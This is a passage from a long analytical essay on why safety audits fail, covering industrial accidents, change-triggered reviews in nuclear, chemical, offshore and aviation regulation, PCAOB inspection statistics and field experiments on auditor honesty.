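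In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA cited the site for 85 wilful or serious violations and collected $77,860 in penalties. Afterwards, it identified more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP over $21 million. The difference suggests that earlier inspections missed a great deal, although the later inspectors also had a better idea of where to look because of the explosion.

### Missing a danger and failing to act on it

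Managers who receive a favourable audit may be less careful than if they had received none. Managers who receive an accurate warning at least have the chance to act. Both problems occurred on Piper Alpha and at Texas City, so it makes more sense to classify individual dangers than whole audits:

| Danger | What reviewers had reported | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha: staff bypassed the permit procedure | Monitoring showed no problems | Detection |
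| Piper Alpha: fire pumps left on manual | A 1983 audit advised against it | Action |
| Longford: no hazard study of Gas Plant 1 | A favourable assessment of the whole system | Detection by the assessors, action by managers who knew |
| Texas City: unreviewed changes and overdue repairs | Auditors reported both more than once | Action |
| Texas City: the tower's faulty level instruments | No finding named the unit | Detection |

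The last two rows are related, which makes it harder to say how much BP knew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says BP's auditors had identified many of the system deficiencies that caused the accident. That is true of the general problems, such as poor maintenance and uncontrolled changes. But a manager who read that hundreds of items were overdue would not have learned which one could kill 15 people. The tower's gauge was not on the refinery's list of overdue critical instruments, so the refinery could have cleared the whole list without checking or repairing it.

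There is a case for calling an audit adequate even if managers ignored the danger it found. Auditors do not run the site. Their job is to reach a sound conclusion and report it, and an auditor who takes charge of repairs will later have to judge their own work. If auditors were blamed whenever managers did nothing, they might also prefer small findings that a site could easily close. By this standard, the 1983 fire audit on Piper Alpha was adequate on the pumps.

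The opposing argument is that people commission audits to reduce risk, and that follow-up is part of the process. An accurate finding can be worded too mildly for the reader to see its importance. BP later admitted that its audits had not flagged how severe the problems at Texas City were. Its auditors also kept finding the same problems, which was good evidence that reporting them to the refinery did not get them fixed.

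It may be most useful to distinguish the audit from the audit system. An audit can have enough coverage and depth even if managers ignore it, but the system around it is inadequate if nobody outside the refinery sees the findings or checks the repairs. The process for correcting faults is itself a safety control, so when a finding recurs, the auditor should report that this control has failed, explain what harm could follow, and send the conclusion to someone with authority over the site manager.

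Better detection achieves little if managers leave most reported dangers unfixed. If auditors find 80% of serious dangers at a site and managers fix 30% of those reported, the audits remove 24% of the dangers. Finding 95% would raise this only to 28.5%, whereas fixing 60% of those reported would raise it to 48%. A board that responds to every accident by ordering more audits may therefore be improving detection when the main problem is repairs.

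BP's reforms addressed both problems. Baker and colleagues describe plans for ten days of fieldwork, outside training for all auditors, and a new group that would independently verify repairs and report overdue ones as far up as the chief executive. They thought the changes would greatly improve the system if BP sustained them.

### Beyond three accidents

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae analysed what investigators said about earlier audits in dozens of reports on major accidents. They treated these statements as counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if the auditing had been different. Investigators tended to explain failure in terms of what somebody should have done better, such as looking beyond paperwork or following up a finding.

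Such explanations are plausible but hard to test. An investigator who writes that a deeper audit would have revealed a fault already knows where the fault was. Almost any failure can also be blamed on an audit that was too rare, too shallow or too easy to ignore, so the reports give little reason to ask whether an audit is the right tool.

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), the same researchers studied ordinary audit reports instead of accidents. They classified a few hundred corrective actions by what each would change, and found that most dealt with documents and administration, and few with physical hazards. They conclude that audits may reassure an organisation more than they address its serious problems.

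This second study avoids selecting cases by their outcome, but it measures the type of action, not its effect on accidents. Correcting a document can matter a great deal. At Texas City, the written start-up procedure did not match what operators did and lacked sufficient instructions. Still, if nearly all the actions from an audit can be completed at a desk, the board should ask whether the auditors found no physical problems or did not look for any.

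### How much can accidents prove?

People hold inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. If auditors find a dangerous valve and the site replaces it, no inquiry follows. Accident reports therefore describe many failed audits and almost no successful ones, so they cannot show what share of audits fail.

One success was recorded only by chance, because an explosion at another refinery had brought the panel's consultants to BP's Whiting refinery in March 2006. They found pressure between several relief valves and the thin metal discs beneath them, which could have made the pressure relief system ineffective. Operators' logs had shown higher pressure than intended at seven of eight such pairs over the previous two years. BP acted promptly, and the case takes up about two pages of a very long report.

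Warnings also look more decisive once the outcome is known. BP's auditors reported late inspections or tests at all five of its American refineries between 2000 and 2005, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. Texas City reported 399 leaks in 2002 and 607 in 2004, while none of the others reported more than 99 in 2005. This may not mean that leaks were a better warning sign, because refineries differ in size and in how fully they report, and it is easy to pick the most telling indicator afterwards.

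Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites will have a major accident in the next ten years. Auditors report serious overdue repairs at eight of those 10, and at 400 of the other 990. Someone who reads only the accident reports will find that 80% of the sites had ignored a warning. But only eight of the 408 sites with a warning (2%) have an accident, compared with two of the 592 sites without a warning (0.3%).

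In this example the warning is worth acting on because it signals about six times the risk. But it does not show that managers who received it should have expected a disaster. Researchers would need audit reports from comparable sites without accidents to estimate the real figures, and companies rarely publish such reports.

Hindsight affects some conclusions more than others. Cullen's inquiry sat for 180 days, so deficiencies he considered easy to find may have been less obvious to an inspector on a short visit. But people at the time could have checked, and many already knew, that the 1983 auditors objected to the fire pumps, that Esso had not done its planned study, and that BP's audits lasted a week and repeated earlier findings.

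The three cases are therefore better evidence of how audits can fail than of how often they do. They also disprove the general claim that a favourable audit, or even a critical one, shows that a site has its major hazards under control. A board can apply them to its own last audit by asking whether the most dangerous unit has had a hazard study, who has seen the auditors test a control in the field, and which findings are repeated from an earlier audit.

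## How have high-hazard regulators tied audits to change?

BP's auditors visited Texas City every three years, and between visits refinery staff made changes without the required hazard reviews. More frequent audits soon become expensive when a process changes often. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors, offshore platforms and aviation have instead added rules under which a change or an accident can prompt a new check. Most of these rules let the company decide, at least at first, whether a change is important enough to count.

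### Reviewing chemical plants' changes in advance

OSHA's process safety standard has separate requirements for audits and for changes. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, the US government's online edition of the regulation, current to August 2026) requires employers to certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance. The audit must verify that the procedures are adequate and that people follow them. At least one person who knows the process must conduct the audit, but the standard doesn't require that person to be independent of the plant's managers. The employer must document a response to each finding and the correction of each deficiency. Employers have to keep only the two most recent reports, so a problem found in four consecutive audits could look as if it had recurred only once.

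The standard also requires management of change. Before changing a process, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must train workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts. If the change is significant enough to alter the plant's technical records, the employer must carry out a safety review before hazardous chemicals go back into the equipment.

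A "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification, is exempt from review. A plant can swap a worn pump for an equivalent one, but a more powerful pump needs a review because it might overfill a vessel. Without this exemption, every new gasket would need a review. But somebody has to check the new pump against the specification, which is difficult at plants with missing or incorrect records.

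The listed changes are to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. A plant that lost half its experienced operators might claim it had changed none of these. OSHA told its regional offices in 2009 that staff cuts and reorganisations can also require a review if they affect anything on the list, but a manager who reads only the regulation could easily miss this.

The standard sets different timings for different checks:

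| Check | When the employer must do it |
|---|---|
| Review of a change | Before making the change |
| Investigation of a serious incident or near miss | Starting within 48 hours |
| Certification that operating procedures are current | Every year |
| Compliance audit | At least every three years |
| Update of the hazard analysis | At least every five years |

A later check may therefore catch a change that an earlier one missed, but it can miss the change too. In guidance appended to the standard, OSHA warns that hazard analysis by checklist works well for a stable process but may miss the most recent changes.

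The main gap is that changes do not make the next audit due sooner. A plant that makes 200 changes in the year after an audit has the same three-year deadline as a plant that makes none. How long the audit's findings remain useful depends heavily on how well the plant reviews its own changes. It makes sense for auditors to test the plant's review procedure early and in depth, and to treat their other conclusions as valid for less time if they find that staff bypass it.

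### Changes a nuclear plant may make alone

American nuclear plants follow a more detailed rule, 10 CFR 50.59, for deciding which changes need approval. The operator compares each proposed change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analysis showing that it is safe. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, current to July 2026, the operator may make the change without approval unless it alters the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meets any of eight criteria.

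Four of the criteria concern increases in risk. The operator needs approval for a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more apply if the change could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the safety analysis did not consider. The last two protect the design limits for barriers against radioactive releases and the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis. For a plant with two backup pumps, the rule might work like this:

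| Proposed change | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Repainting a pump | The change affects no safety function, so the eight criteria do not come into play |
| Fitting a motor that starts slightly more slowly | The operator writes an evaluation, and goes ahead if any increase in risk is minimal |
| Putting both pumps under one new software controller | The operator needs approval if a software fault could stop both and the safety analysis never considered this |
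| Using a different computer model to calculate cooling | The operator needs approval unless the NRC has already approved the model for that purpose |

The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change made under the rule did not need approval, and send summaries to the NRC at least every 24 months. These records give inspectors a list of decisions to recheck, including those where the operator judged that a change would increase risk only minimally. But the NRC may not receive the summary until almost two years after the change.

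Small increases in risk can also accumulate, because operators compare each new change with a safety analysis that already includes the earlier ones. The rule sets no separate limit on the total. If an operator made ten changes that each raised the frequency of an accident by 5%, and considered each increase minimal, the frequency would rise by 63% in total. Many changes reduce risk, so the total does not necessarily rise.

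The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) set the current criteria, replacing ones that operators had applied inconsistently. Operators still had to use judgement in applying the new criteria. The operator of the San Onofre plant in California installed redesigned steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after concluding under 50.59 that most aspects of the new design did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. The operator closed the plant permanently in 2013.

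The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to question the operator's evaluation. A full licensing review might not have prevented the damage, because the designers' computer model had underestimated the flow conditions that made the tubes vibrate, and NRC reviewers might have accepted its results. But a review would have given outside specialists a reason to examine the design before installation.

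#### A proposal to approve the process instead of each change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now wants to let operators make more changes without its prior approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the 553-page proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the NRC issued on 1 July 2026. Two parts of the proposal would amend 10 CFR 50.59.

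The first would let an operator use a computer model of accident risk to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or malfunctions. For existing plants, the model would estimate how much the change affects the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC would have to have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the model would have to cover the proposed change fully. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and backup protections.

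A number makes it easier for two engineers to agree on what "minimal" means. It may also make them overconfident, because a model's results leave out any failure that nobody included in the model. The NRC would partly address this by keeping the separate criteria for new types of accident and malfunction.

The second part would let an operator adopt a new safety analysis method without prior approval if it had an approved programme for checking that its models were credible. The NRC would then review how the operator tests its models instead of judging each model itself. The agency argues that computing has advanced greatly since 1999 and that the present rule can discourage operators from using better tools.

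This could work well where methods change faster than a regulator can review them, but one flawed programme could let through many flawed models. The NRC would reduce that danger by approving a programme only for specified methods, because it considers a single generic process unsuitable for such different reactors and calculations. Inspectors would still need to test some of the resulting models, since a credible written procedure does not show that engineers apply it properly.

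The proposal implements a May 2025 executive order. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the order gives the NRC 18 months to finalise its revised rules, so the deadline is November 2026.

### Offshore safety cases

After Piper Alpha, Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms, documents in which the operator sets out the major hazards and argues that it has them under control. The current regulations, from 2015, require the operator to revise the case whenever appropriate. A revision that makes a material change cannot take effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator directs.

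The full review can reveal combined effects that individual revisions miss. Suppose a platform adds a few workers each year, its fire pumps age, and new research shows that one type of fire spreads faster than engineers thought. Each of these may look immaterial on its own, but together they may leave people without enough time to reach the lifeboats. Under 50.59, by contrast, the operator assesses one change at a time.

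The original 1992 regulations made operators resubmit their safety cases every three years. In 2005 Britain replaced resubmission with the five-year review, so the regulator no longer reassesses every case on a fixed schedule and has more time to inspect platforms. Inspection matters because a well-argued safety case doesn't show whether crews follow the procedures in it.

### A trigger with a time limit

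Reviewing a change in advance shows what people expect to happen, but it also helps to have someone independent check later how the change worked out. The NRC requires this kind of later review for emergency preparedness, which includes a plant's sirens, drills and arrangements with local authorities. The rule is 10 CFR 50.54(t), in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. Nearly all the paragraphs of section 50.54 are conditions of every reactor's operating licence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), so an operator that skips the review breaches its licence.

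The reviewers must have no direct responsibility for running the emergency programme. The operator can have them review all of it at least every 12 months, or it can schedule reviews according to performance indicators and changes. Under the second option, if a change in staff, procedures, equipment or facilities could harm preparedness, a review must take place as soon as reasonably practicable and within 12 months. Reviewers must still cover every element at least once every 24 months.

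Suppose a plant on the second option completes a full review in January 2026 and moves its emergency control centre in March. It should review the move soon afterwards, and must do so by March 2027. If nobody recognises that the move matters, and so no review is triggered, the 24-month limit still requires reviewers to look at the control centre again by January 2028.

Whether this is better than a yearly review depends on how many harmful changes the plant recognises. Suppose changes happen at random times, and reviewers examine each recognised change after two months, or at the next full review if that comes first. Unrecognised changes wait for the full review, which is 12 months away on average. With a yearly review of everything, the average wait is six months.

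| Share of changes that the plant recognises | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 3 months |
| 60% | About 6 months |
| 50% | About 7 months |

The second option therefore matches yearly reviews only if the plant recognises about 60% of harmful changes and acts on them promptly. If the plant always took the full 12 months allowed after a change, the average wait would be nine months even if it recognised every harmful change.

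The NRC's July 2026 proposal would also revise the emergency-preparedness rules, partly to remove "prescriptive language of lesser safety significance", so these requirements may change. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose deep periodic assessments of matters that change slowly, such as governance, along with reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

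### Inspectors who stay on site

A regulator can also keep its own staff at the plant so that it doesn't depend on the company's account of what has changed. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They work on site full time and can walk through the plant, watch the control room and read the day's list of equipment problems. If operators start using an unofficial workaround, an inspector may see it the next day, even though no change record exists.

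Resident inspectors may come to share the staff's view of what is normal, as BP's internal auditors did. The NRC therefore limits how long an inspector can stay at one site and sends visiting specialists to do other inspections. An evaluator who works inside an AI company would face the same risk.

Inspectors stationed at a plant can still fail to recognise a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the site. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC had carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered the operator a good performer.

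That case shows the risk of letting past results decide how closely inspectors look. Sending more inspectors to a plant with a poor record is reasonable. But if inspectors look less closely at a plant with a good record, they will find fewer faults, and its record will stay good whether or not the plant is safe.

### Monitoring countries' aviation oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. From 2005 to 2010 these audits ran on a six-year cycle. In 2010 ICAO's member states agreed to replace the cycle with continuous monitoring, which became fully operational in 2013.

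One reason was that each audit showed a country's oversight only as it was at the time. If that oversight changed materially once a year, the model in the earlier section implies that a finding on a six-year cycle would be current only 17% of the time. A uniform cycle also gave countries with little need for a visit the same priority as those with serious problems.

Governments now report online on their laws, their compliance with ICAO's standards and their progress in correcting earlier findings. ICAO combines these reports with other information about risk to decide where to send a full audit team, where a shorter visit is enough, and which corrections it can check from documents alone.

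ICAO's "continuous" monitoring is more continuous in gathering information than in testing. ICAO has no resident inspectors in national aviation authorities, so between visits it relies heavily on what governments report. A country that loses half its inspectors and doesn't update its answers may look the same as before. ICAO can treat late or missing reports as a reason to visit, but an inaccurate report that arrives on time is harder to detect.

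### Extra audits after an accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. The New York Times, which had seen an FAA presentation of the results, reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits (37%) and Spirit 7 of 13 (54%). In one check, Spirit mechanics used a hotel key card to test a door seal.

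Such high failure rates in six weeks suggest that the usual inspections had missed, or failed to correct, widespread problems. The percentages are not the share of aircraft with defects, though, because a product audit checks part of the production process. The FAA also chose the areas after an accident, and the failures varied in seriousness. The FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork audits. That October, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

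The panel had come off because four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for rivet repairs, and nobody recorded its removal, as required. Without that record, nothing prompted an inspection when workers closed it again. Management of change can fail in the same way at a chemical plant, because a rule triggered by recorded changes misses any change that nobody records. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found in 2025 that the FAA had also failed to address repeated problems with how Boeing documented the removal of parts.

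A rule the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 2024 requires a chemical plant that has a reportable accident to use an independent third party for its next compliance audit. This mainly changes who does the audit. An outside auditor could catch familiar faults that the plant's own auditors have stopped noticing, but the requirement applies only after an accident, which an earlier audit might have prevented.

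The rule has also changed too often to be tested. EPA adopted a similar requirement in 2017 and withdrew it in 2019, before plants had to comply. The 2024 version gave plants until May 2027 to comply, but EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule.

### Enough staff to respond

Change-based reviews make an audit team's workload harder to predict. Suppose a team can handle six reviews a month and receives four on average. If reviews arrive independently, the team will receive seven or more in about one month in nine, and more often if changes come in bursts. It then has to postpone some reviews or do them less thoroughly. Managers who know a backlog will delay their project have another reason to call a change minor.

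FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has been losing staff at an unusually high rate, and that the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". These losses strengthen the case for letting operators approve more of their own changes, because the remaining reviewers could concentrate on the important ones. But they also make doing so riskier, because it takes experience to judge whether an operator has wrongly called a change minor.

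### How well do these rules work?

Nobody has good evidence on how many accidents these rules prevent. Regulators usually introduce them after a disaster, together with new equipment, training and penalties, and apply them to every site at once, so there is no similar group of sites for comparison. Resident inspectors and 50.59 may explain the long fall in serious events at American nuclear plants, but so may better maintenance and more experienced operators.

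There is more evidence on whether companies follow the rules, and it is mixed. OSHA citations show that some refineries were still skipping reviews years after the law first required them. But inspectors choose where to look, so the citations don't show what proportion of reviews were skipped overall.

Regulators could estimate that proportion without waiting for accidents. Experienced NRC reviewers could reclassify a random sample of the changes that operators made without approval, just as an auditor can recheck changes that managers called minor. If they found that 10% had needed approval, the NRC would have reason to narrow what operators can decide alone.

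## Who checks the auditors, and what have those checks found?

A board or regulator usually can't tell from an audit report whether the auditor did the work properly. Someone can check by reading the auditor's records, repeating some of the tests, or comparing the conclusions with what happened later. Regulators and researchers who have checked audits of company accounts and factory pollution in these ways have often found that the auditor's evidence did not support the conclusion.

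### Ways to check an audit

Suppose an auditor reports that a site's crews always test for gas before welding. The working papers should record which permits the auditor sampled, whom they asked and how they reached the conclusion. A reviewer can then judge whether the evidence is good enough. Ten permits from one quiet week would not be, even if every crew does test for gas. But the reviewer cannot tell from the papers alone whether the auditor visited the jobs listed, or what the auditor would have found in a unit they left out.

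A reviewer can expose a false or careless record by repeating the auditor's test, for example by taking a new gas reading at the same job. A different result may only mean that conditions have changed, so the reviewer has to repeat the test soon after the auditor leaves, or repeat enough tests to see whether the auditor's results mostly make the site look safer than the repeats do. Auditors may also be less likely to invent results if they know a reviewer might repeat their tests. If a reviewer repeats a random fifth of an auditor's tests, an auditor who invents ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

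Later events can show whether an audit's conclusion was right, but they are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. A fire the following week does not prove that the audit was poor, because the site may have changed or a generally reliable control may have failed once. Years without a fire also prove little. If poor auditing tripled a site's chance of a major fire from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, a regulator would expect three fires over ten years at 100 badly audited sites and one at 100 well-audited sites. That difference could easily be due to chance.

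### What American inspectors find in financial audits

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Some people have proposed a similar body to oversee AI auditors. PCAOB inspectors rely mainly on working papers. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), they select parts of an audit, read the papers and interview the audit team. The most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed. About three-quarters of the audits in the 2024 selections had some deficiency, but many deficiencies were less serious, such as a failure to tell the client's audit committee something.

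The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency rose for several years and then fell sharply:

| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four US firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | About 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The figures for all firms in 2020 and 2021 come from CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025), and the Big Four figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The latest figures, based on 780 audits by 143 firms, come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). PCAOB staff estimated the 2022 rate in 2023, and initially put the 2024 rate at 39%.

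A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors usually cannot tell whether they are, because they see only the auditor's records and what the company published. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, says that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. (The 312 appear to be the audits by the six largest firms.) This should reassure investors somewhat, but it is a poor measure of how well the auditors worked. Most accounts are correct even when the audit is poor, just as most pipes are empty even when a permit officer signs without testing for gas.

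Some deficient audits miss errors. Inspectors found 18 deficient audits at Ernst & Young (EY) in 2024, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). After those inspections, one company corrected its accounts, and that company and another disclosed additional serious weaknesses in their financial controls.

#### Why these are not industry-wide rates

PCAOB inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they consider them risky. Of the 64 EY audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 for risk, 12 at random and 4 to examine particular topics. The PCAOB says that its selection is not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

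Selecting high-risk audits more often can inflate the deficiency rate that inspectors find. Suppose a country has 200 high-risk audits, 40% of them deficient, and 800 ordinary audits, 10% of them deficient. The true rate is 16%. If inspectors review 80 high-risk audits and 20 ordinary ones, they will find about 34 deficient audits out of 100, more than double the true rate. They could correct for this if they knew each audit's chance of selection and published results for each group separately.

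The overall rate also gives smaller firms, which tend to do worse, far more weight than their share of investors' money. The six largest firms account for about 40% of the audits reviewed in 2025, but the Big Four alone audit companies worth roughly 80% of the American stock market. On the other hand, inspectors read only parts of each file, so some audits they passed may have had serious deficiencies elsewhere.

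Audits selected at random should give a better idea of the general standard than those selected for risk. For 2024, the PCAOB expected 19% of the randomly selected audits to have a Part I.A deficiency, compared with 37% of those selected for risk. In 2023 the figures were 39% and 40%, so audits selected for risk were hardly more likely to be deficient than those selected at random. All four figures are below the overall rate for their year, which suggests that they leave out some inspections, probably of smaller firms.

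The random sample for a single firm is too small to estimate its deficiency rate precisely. None of EY's 12 random selections in 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency, but the true rate could still be as high as 22%, just as it could for a control that worked in all 12 observed uses.

### Better audits or a more lenient inspector?

The drop in deficient audits in 2025 is too large to be due to chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds against the Big Four improving this much by chance at about 14,000 to one. The author had an AI model do the calculation and then checked it. The calculation assumes the inspected audits were chosen at random, which most were not, but EY's drop is striking even among the audits that inspectors chose by risk, from 17 deficient out of 48 in 2024 to 3 out of 48 in 2025.

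The firms may have improved. EY credits several years of investment in technology, among other changes, according to CFO Dive. PCAOB staff attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

The inspectors may also have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced nearly all the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge draft findings in private before the report comes out, so the public cannot see what the board removed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests that this happened but describes any explanation as speculative.

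Results from elsewhere narrow the possibilities a little. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), reported significant findings in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, almost unchanged from 24% the year before. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey of regulators in which findings rose slightly in 2025. The PCAOB's own rate for foreign members of the large audit networks also rose, from 24% to 26%. The networks therefore seem unlikely to have improved their audits everywhere at once, but their American firms could have improved theirs separately. The rise in the foreign rate also makes a general loss of rigour at the PCAOB less likely, though the PCAOB could still have become more lenient towards the largest American firms.

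The PCAOB could test this by having its current inspectors review a sample of files from 2023 without seeing the original findings. If they found far fewer deficiencies than the original inspectors did, the standard of inspection would have changed. Experienced reviewers from another country could do the same with files from 2025.

Even rigorous inspections cover old work. The inspection reports on the Big Four published in August 2026 mostly cover audits of 2024 accounts. By then, most of the companies had already received an auditor's opinion on their 2025 accounts.

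### Reviewing internal auditors every five years

Internal auditors have no equivalent of the PCAOB, but the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, require an external quality assessment of the internal audit function at least once every five years. A qualified assessor from outside the organisation judges whether the function follows the standards and achieves its goals. At least one member of the assessment team must be a certified internal auditor, and the assessor must give the full results directly to the board.

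The internal audit function may instead assess itself and have an independent outsider validate the result. This costs less, but an assessor who starts from the function's own account is more likely to overlook anything that account left out. Between external assessments, the function's head must monitor quality continuously and carry out periodic self-assessments.

In the ageing model, a finding about a process that changes every month would be current less than 2% of the time over a five-year cycle. A frontier AI developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about 16 between assessments. An assessor who judged that the auditors tested the safeguards on the first model well would have little evidence about their work on the last.

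The assessor can say more about things that change slowly, such as whether the auditors report to the board, can see any document they ask for, and have the skills they need. The assessor could also check how quickly the audit function responds to change by measuring how long each of the last ten material changes took to appear in the audit plan. A median of three weeks would give the board some reason to expect a prompt response to the next change, whatever it was, while a median of nine months would mean the auditors were permanently behind.

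Even this finding applies only to the team that was assessed. If the head of internal audit leaves and half the staff follow, the board should not wait four more years for another assessment. It could agree in advance on events that trigger a smaller external review.

### Paying pollution auditors differently

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state's environmental regulator. Since the plant chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports high readings risks losing the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

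The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly.

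Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

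This is stronger evidence than accident reports can provide, because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution as well as paperwork. But they introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A company that copied only the central payment might benefit much less.

The reform also dealt with auditors who could find the right answer but had reasons not to report it. It would not have helped the inspectors at the Anacortes refinery, who did not know enough about metal damage to recognise the danger. Internal auditors have a further problem, because the organisation they audit always pays them. Its board can still set their pay and assignments, instead of leaving this to the managers they audit, and can hire an outsider to repeat some of their tests.

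### More inspections, or better-aimed ones?

The same four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat, on the regulator's own inspections (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator doubled its inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants, and the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which plants to visit.

The plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly more. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. The regulator normally inspected half the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

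The researchers estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, not from a direct comparison, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring between visits would have helped it choose which plants to inspect.

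If a board responds to rapid change by doubling the number of audits but schedules the extra ones on a fixed rotation, most of them will go to processes that have barely changed. Using change records and incident reports to choose what to audit would probably find more problems, although staff can leave things out of both.

Random visits are still worth keeping, because inspectors who go only where they expect trouble cannot tell how often they are wrong about the other sites. The PCAOB's mix of random and risk-based selections makes sense for this reason, but a dozen random files per firm is very few.

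### The inspector's working day

The number of violations an inspector records can also depend on their schedule. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied about 12,000 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey for *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). Inspectors recorded roughly 3% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past the time they usually finished work. They recorded more after visiting a place with many violations.

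The first effect alone would mean about 9% fewer violations on the fourth visit of the day than on the first. Ibanez and Toffel did not assign schedules at random, so they adjusted statistically for differences between inspectors and between businesses. The most natural explanation is that inspectors were tired or hurried, but another difference between morning and afternoon visits could explain part of the result.

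These effects are much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat, and they can occur even when auditors are honest. They matter most when comparing sites or years. If an audit team always visits the shutdown system last, on the afternoon before its flight home, a steady fall in findings there may be due more to the timetable than to the equipment. Changing the order of visits takes almost no effort, and a team can reserve its mornings for the most dangerous units.

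### Comfort or knowledge?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management, as people wanted assurance about complicated work they could not observe. Auditors often had no agreed way to measure the quality of that work, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling it instead. Organisations then built systems that were easy to audit, with plenty of records.

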